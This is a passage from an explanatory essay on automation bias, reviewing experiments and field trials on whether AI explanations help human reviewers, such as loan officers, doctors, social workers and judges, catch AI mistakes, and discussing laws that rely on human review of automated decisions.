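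People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its good predictions more closely, and they were worse at correcting a large mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. People who could see that weight stayed closer to the model's price than people who couldn't. The result held when the researchers scaled the prices down to typical American levels and recruited 750 new participants.

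The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. When they added a note saying that the apartment was unusual, the difference almost disappeared. In another experiment, people estimated all the prices before seeing the model, and those who then saw its weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments.

These results complicate the case for points tables. An auditor with plenty of time can use a readable table to find an objectionable rule, but a loan officer who looks at the same table for every applicant may be less likely to notice when it doesn't fit one of them.

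Bansal and colleagues tested explanations with an AI about as accurate as the participants, so that copying it would not be enough to do well. The 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI's answers always came with a confidence level. Some participants also saw highlighting on the words that supported the answer or, for the LSAT questions, a short written argument.

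One study tested people working with an AI on beer reviews, book reviews and LSAT questions. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI alone 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89 per cent of the time, and those who also saw an explanation were right 88 per cent. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks compared with showing only the answer and confidence. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explanations tended to help when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. They didn't hurt on book reviews, perhaps because most people found the AI's mistakes there easy to spot.

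### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' g is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the usual spread of scores. The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A likely reason is that people who are better at a task can more easily tell when the AI is wrong.

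In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update to their earlier work, covering 420 papers on generative AI (*AutoAnalysis*, 2026). AI agents did most of the work of finding and reading the papers. People with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison.

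The update also found larger gains over people working alone in experiments where the AI explained itself. This is only tentative evidence that explanations help, because the analysis was exploratory and those experiments may have differed in other ways. The analysis also compares people who have an AI with people who don't, so people can score better by agreeing more with an AI that is usually right, even if they become worse at noticing its mistakes.

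### When explanations made checking easy

Vasconcelos and colleagues thought explanations had shown little benefit in earlier experiments because checking them took about as much work as doing the task itself. They tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI named the right exit 80 per cent of the time, and some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

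The highlighted route reduced over-reliance on the largest mazes, which were hard to solve unaided, but made no clear difference on small and medium ones. Written directions ("left, up, right") did not help, because people had to trace them through the maze. In a small follow-up, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong exit. People also over-relied less when each correct answer earned a bonus of 50 cents instead of one cent.

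Their argument amounts to a simple rule. A reviewer will check an output if

chance it is wrong × chance that checking reveals this × value of catching the mistake > effort of checking

Suppose the loan officer thinks one recommendation in five is wrong, expects to catch half of the mistakes he looks for, and values each catch at €20. Checking a recommendation is then worth 0.2 × 0.5 × €20 = €2 to him. If reading the whole file costs him €5 in time and effort, he won't do it. An explanation that points to the relevant line of a bank statement might cut the cost to €1, and then he will check. But if the explanation sounds so expert that he thinks only one recommendation in fifty is wrong, checking is worth €0.20 to him, and he will skip it even at €1.

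The same explanation can make a decision easier to check and make checking seem unnecessary. Which effect is stronger depends on the explanation and the task, so it isn't surprising that experiments disagree.

Buçinca and colleagues tried to make people think about an AI's suggestions rather than make its explanations easier. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace whichever ingredient had the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly three times out of four. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see them.

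When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed its advice 64 per cent of the time if they had seen it immediately. With designs that encouraged thought, they followed it 48 per cent of the time, and the share who found the right ingredient rose from 8 to 27 per cent, still well below the 49 per cent who found it on the same questions without any AI. Across all questions, people were about equally accurate with either approach, because those who relied less on the AI also missed out on some of its good advice.

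The method also made people somewhat less satisfied. They tended to do better when the AI was wrong if they were using designs they liked and trusted less. People found the designs that encouraged thought more complex, but their average ratings for trust and for wanting to use the system did not differ significantly from those for the other designs. People who enjoy mental effort benefited more, so an employer can't assume that the method will work equally well for all its staff.

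### Explanations written by language models

Unlike highlighted words, a language model's explanation can give an argument that a reader can follow. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that such explanations helped people answer LSAT questions. When people saw only the AI's answer, they agreed with it in 62.5 per cent of the cases where it was right and corrected 27.5 per cent of its mistakes. When they also saw a language model's explanation, these figures rose to 89.2 and 47.5 per cent, and their overall accuracy rose from 48.5 to 72.5 per cent. The results imply that the AI was right about 60 per cent of the time, so people with explanations clearly outperformed it.

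This is one of the strongest results in favour of explanations, and it contrasts with what Bansal and colleagues found on the same kind of question. They used explanations of at most two sentences, which a person had written to support each answer. The language model's explanations may have given readers more to check against the question. Explanations by experts also had a much smaller effect than the language model's in the newer study.

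*Is That Clear?* (2026) describes a study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, while links to sources helped them reject wrong ones. Both explanations and links could also make people less willing to ask follow-up questions.

Feedback on a model's earlier answers also seems to affect how much people rely on it. According to *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), when people received no such feedback, language models changed their minds in 89 per cent of final trials if they had been unsure, and in 44 per cent if they had been confident. Reliance fell to roughly the level of chance only when people were very confident and had learned that the model was consistently unhelpful. A loan officer rarely gets this kind of feedback about the applicants he refuses.

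Doctors can also find a wrong answer convincing when it comes with sources. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians on exam-style questions, first alone and then with a language model's answer and citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 mistakes but gave up 23 correct answers.

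In 48 cases, the doctor had started with the right answer and the model was wrong. Doctors kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no citation supported the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the doctors rated the citations themselves, so some may have rated them generously because the answer had already persuaded them. Paying attention to the citations was still sensible, because the model was right on 93 per cent of the questions where most doctors thought a citation supported its answer, and on 66 per cent of the others. A doctor who trusts answers that seem well supported will usually be right, but has little protection when the support is misleading.

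### What reconciles the results

Explanations seem to reduce over-reliance when they let someone check the output against something outside the explanation with less work than doing the task unaided. A route drawn through a maze does this, because anyone can see whether the line crosses a wall. The weights in the apartment model show how it calculated the price, but someone would only realise the price is too high if they had already noticed the three bathrooms. Highlighted words in a beer review are accurate quotations, but a reader has to read the rest of the review to know whether they are representative.

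The accuracy of the AI explains much of the remaining disagreement between studies. When the AI is much more accurate than its users, almost anything that makes them agree with it more often raises their score. When they are about equally accurate, people gain only if they can tell which of its answers to reject. Forming their own view first also seems to help people, as in the apartment and meal experiments, though it makes them miss some good advice.

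The reasons given for refusing a loan include both factual claims and judgements. A loan officer can check the figure for an applicant's debts against her bank statements in a minute or two, but he has to rely on his own judgement to decide whether the debts are too high. If the applicant's name influenced the model, the explanation will probably not mention it. Explanations may therefore help reviewers catch errors in the data but do little about bias.

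### Laboratory tasks and real decisions

Some of these experiments used tasks, such as solving mazes, that professionals like loan officers rarely do at work, and many participants were online workers who earned a few dollars. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no bias all used experts on the kind of task they do at work. The few studies that found bias among such experts found much weaker evidence of it.

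Experts can over-trust explanations too. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Visual explanations did not remove this effect. The clinicians were assessing written cases, though, so carelessness could not harm a real patient.

The best evidence from real decisions comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in a US county where teams of social workers decide which reported families to investigate. For some of 4,681 reports, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 that estimated a child's risk of being taken into foster care. They could ignore the score, and the county investigated about the same share of families whether or not the teams could see it.

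Children in the group with the tool had 21 per cent fewer hospital stays for injuries. The workers investigated high-scoring children no more often than before, so they were not simply following the score. Notes from their discussions suggest that the tool freed them to consider things it didn't cover, such as recent changes in the family. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams also did better than the algorithm would have alone, but this is less certain than the main result because the trial could not include a group in which the algorithm decided by itself. The workers saw a score without individual reasons, so the trial is better evidence about human review than about explanations.

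Judges, by contrast, often reject the advice. In one experiment cited in *Man and machine* (2026), judges followed a pretrial risk tool's recommendations 70 per cent of the time. In another study, of 62 judges, some outperformed the algorithm, apparently by using relevant information it lacked. The less successful judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which predicts misconduct poorly. Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges often overrule recommendations to release defendants, and treat black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

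Most of these experiments study people who make or review decisions, so they provide less evidence about the people affected by those decisions. A refused loan applicant can challenge the bank's decision but can't overrule it. She has more to gain from finding a mistake than an online worker in an experiment does, and she knows her own history, so she can spot a wrong date more easily than the loan officer can. But if the bank's letter sounds sensible, she may assume there is no mistake and not look for one.

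### Laws that rely on a human reviewer

Many laws treat a human reviewer as the main protection against bad automated decisions. Green studied 41 policies on government algorithms, including laws, official guidance and manuals for particular tools. Some restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, as the GDPR does. Others let officials depart from the algorithm's advice, or require their involvement to be "meaningful".

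Organizations can easily avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. Giving that employee real discretion doesn't solve the problem if people are bad at judging when to override the software. Policies that ask for meaningful human involvement usually expect the reviewer to understand the system, and many recommend explanations to help with this. But Green argues that explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

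How often people agree with the software is a poor test of whether their review is a formality, although some official guidance treats frequent agreement as a sign that it is. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people overrode the AI in 30.5 per cent of cases, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. A rule that rewarded overrides could lead people to reject correct advice more often.

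Green also objects that a human reviewer can make a flawed system look acceptable. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court allowed judges to use COMPAS partly because they could overrule it. If review doesn't work, the public gets a false sense of security, and the blame for a bad decision falls on the employee who approved it instead of the officials who chose the software.

According to *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026), Article 14 of the EU's AI Act says that people who oversee high-risk systems should "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on them. Awareness is a weak remedy, since automation bias has persisted despite training and explicit warnings. The 2023 SCHUFA ruling deals better with part of the problem, because a credit score can count as an automated decision even if a bank employee signs off, as long as the bank relied heavily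 on the score.

Grimon and Mills's results are a strong counterexample to the view that human discretion doesn't improve outcomes. The social workers had information the algorithm lacked, discussed cases in groups and knew what records went into the score. A loan officer working alone and in a hurry from the same file as the model has no extra information and no colleagues to discuss the case with. The trial therefore shows that human review can work under good conditions, but it doesn't contradict Green's narrower point that legislators should not assume it does.

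Green would replace that assumption with a requirement for evidence. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify the choice in writing and show that the planned human review works. The public would then have to approve the plan. The child protection trial provides the kind of evidence this rule would require, but few agencies could afford a trial for every tool they buy.

A cheaper test would be to slip cases with known mistakes into the reviewers' ordinary work and count how many they accept. A bank could take an old application, add someone else's default, and see whether the loan officer notices that the name or address doesn't match. This would measure over-reliance directly, and the bank could repeat it with and without explanations. The test would work only for mistakes the bank knows how to plant. It would not show whether the officer can recognise a refusal influenced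 by the applicant's name, because the applicant's file would look the same either way.
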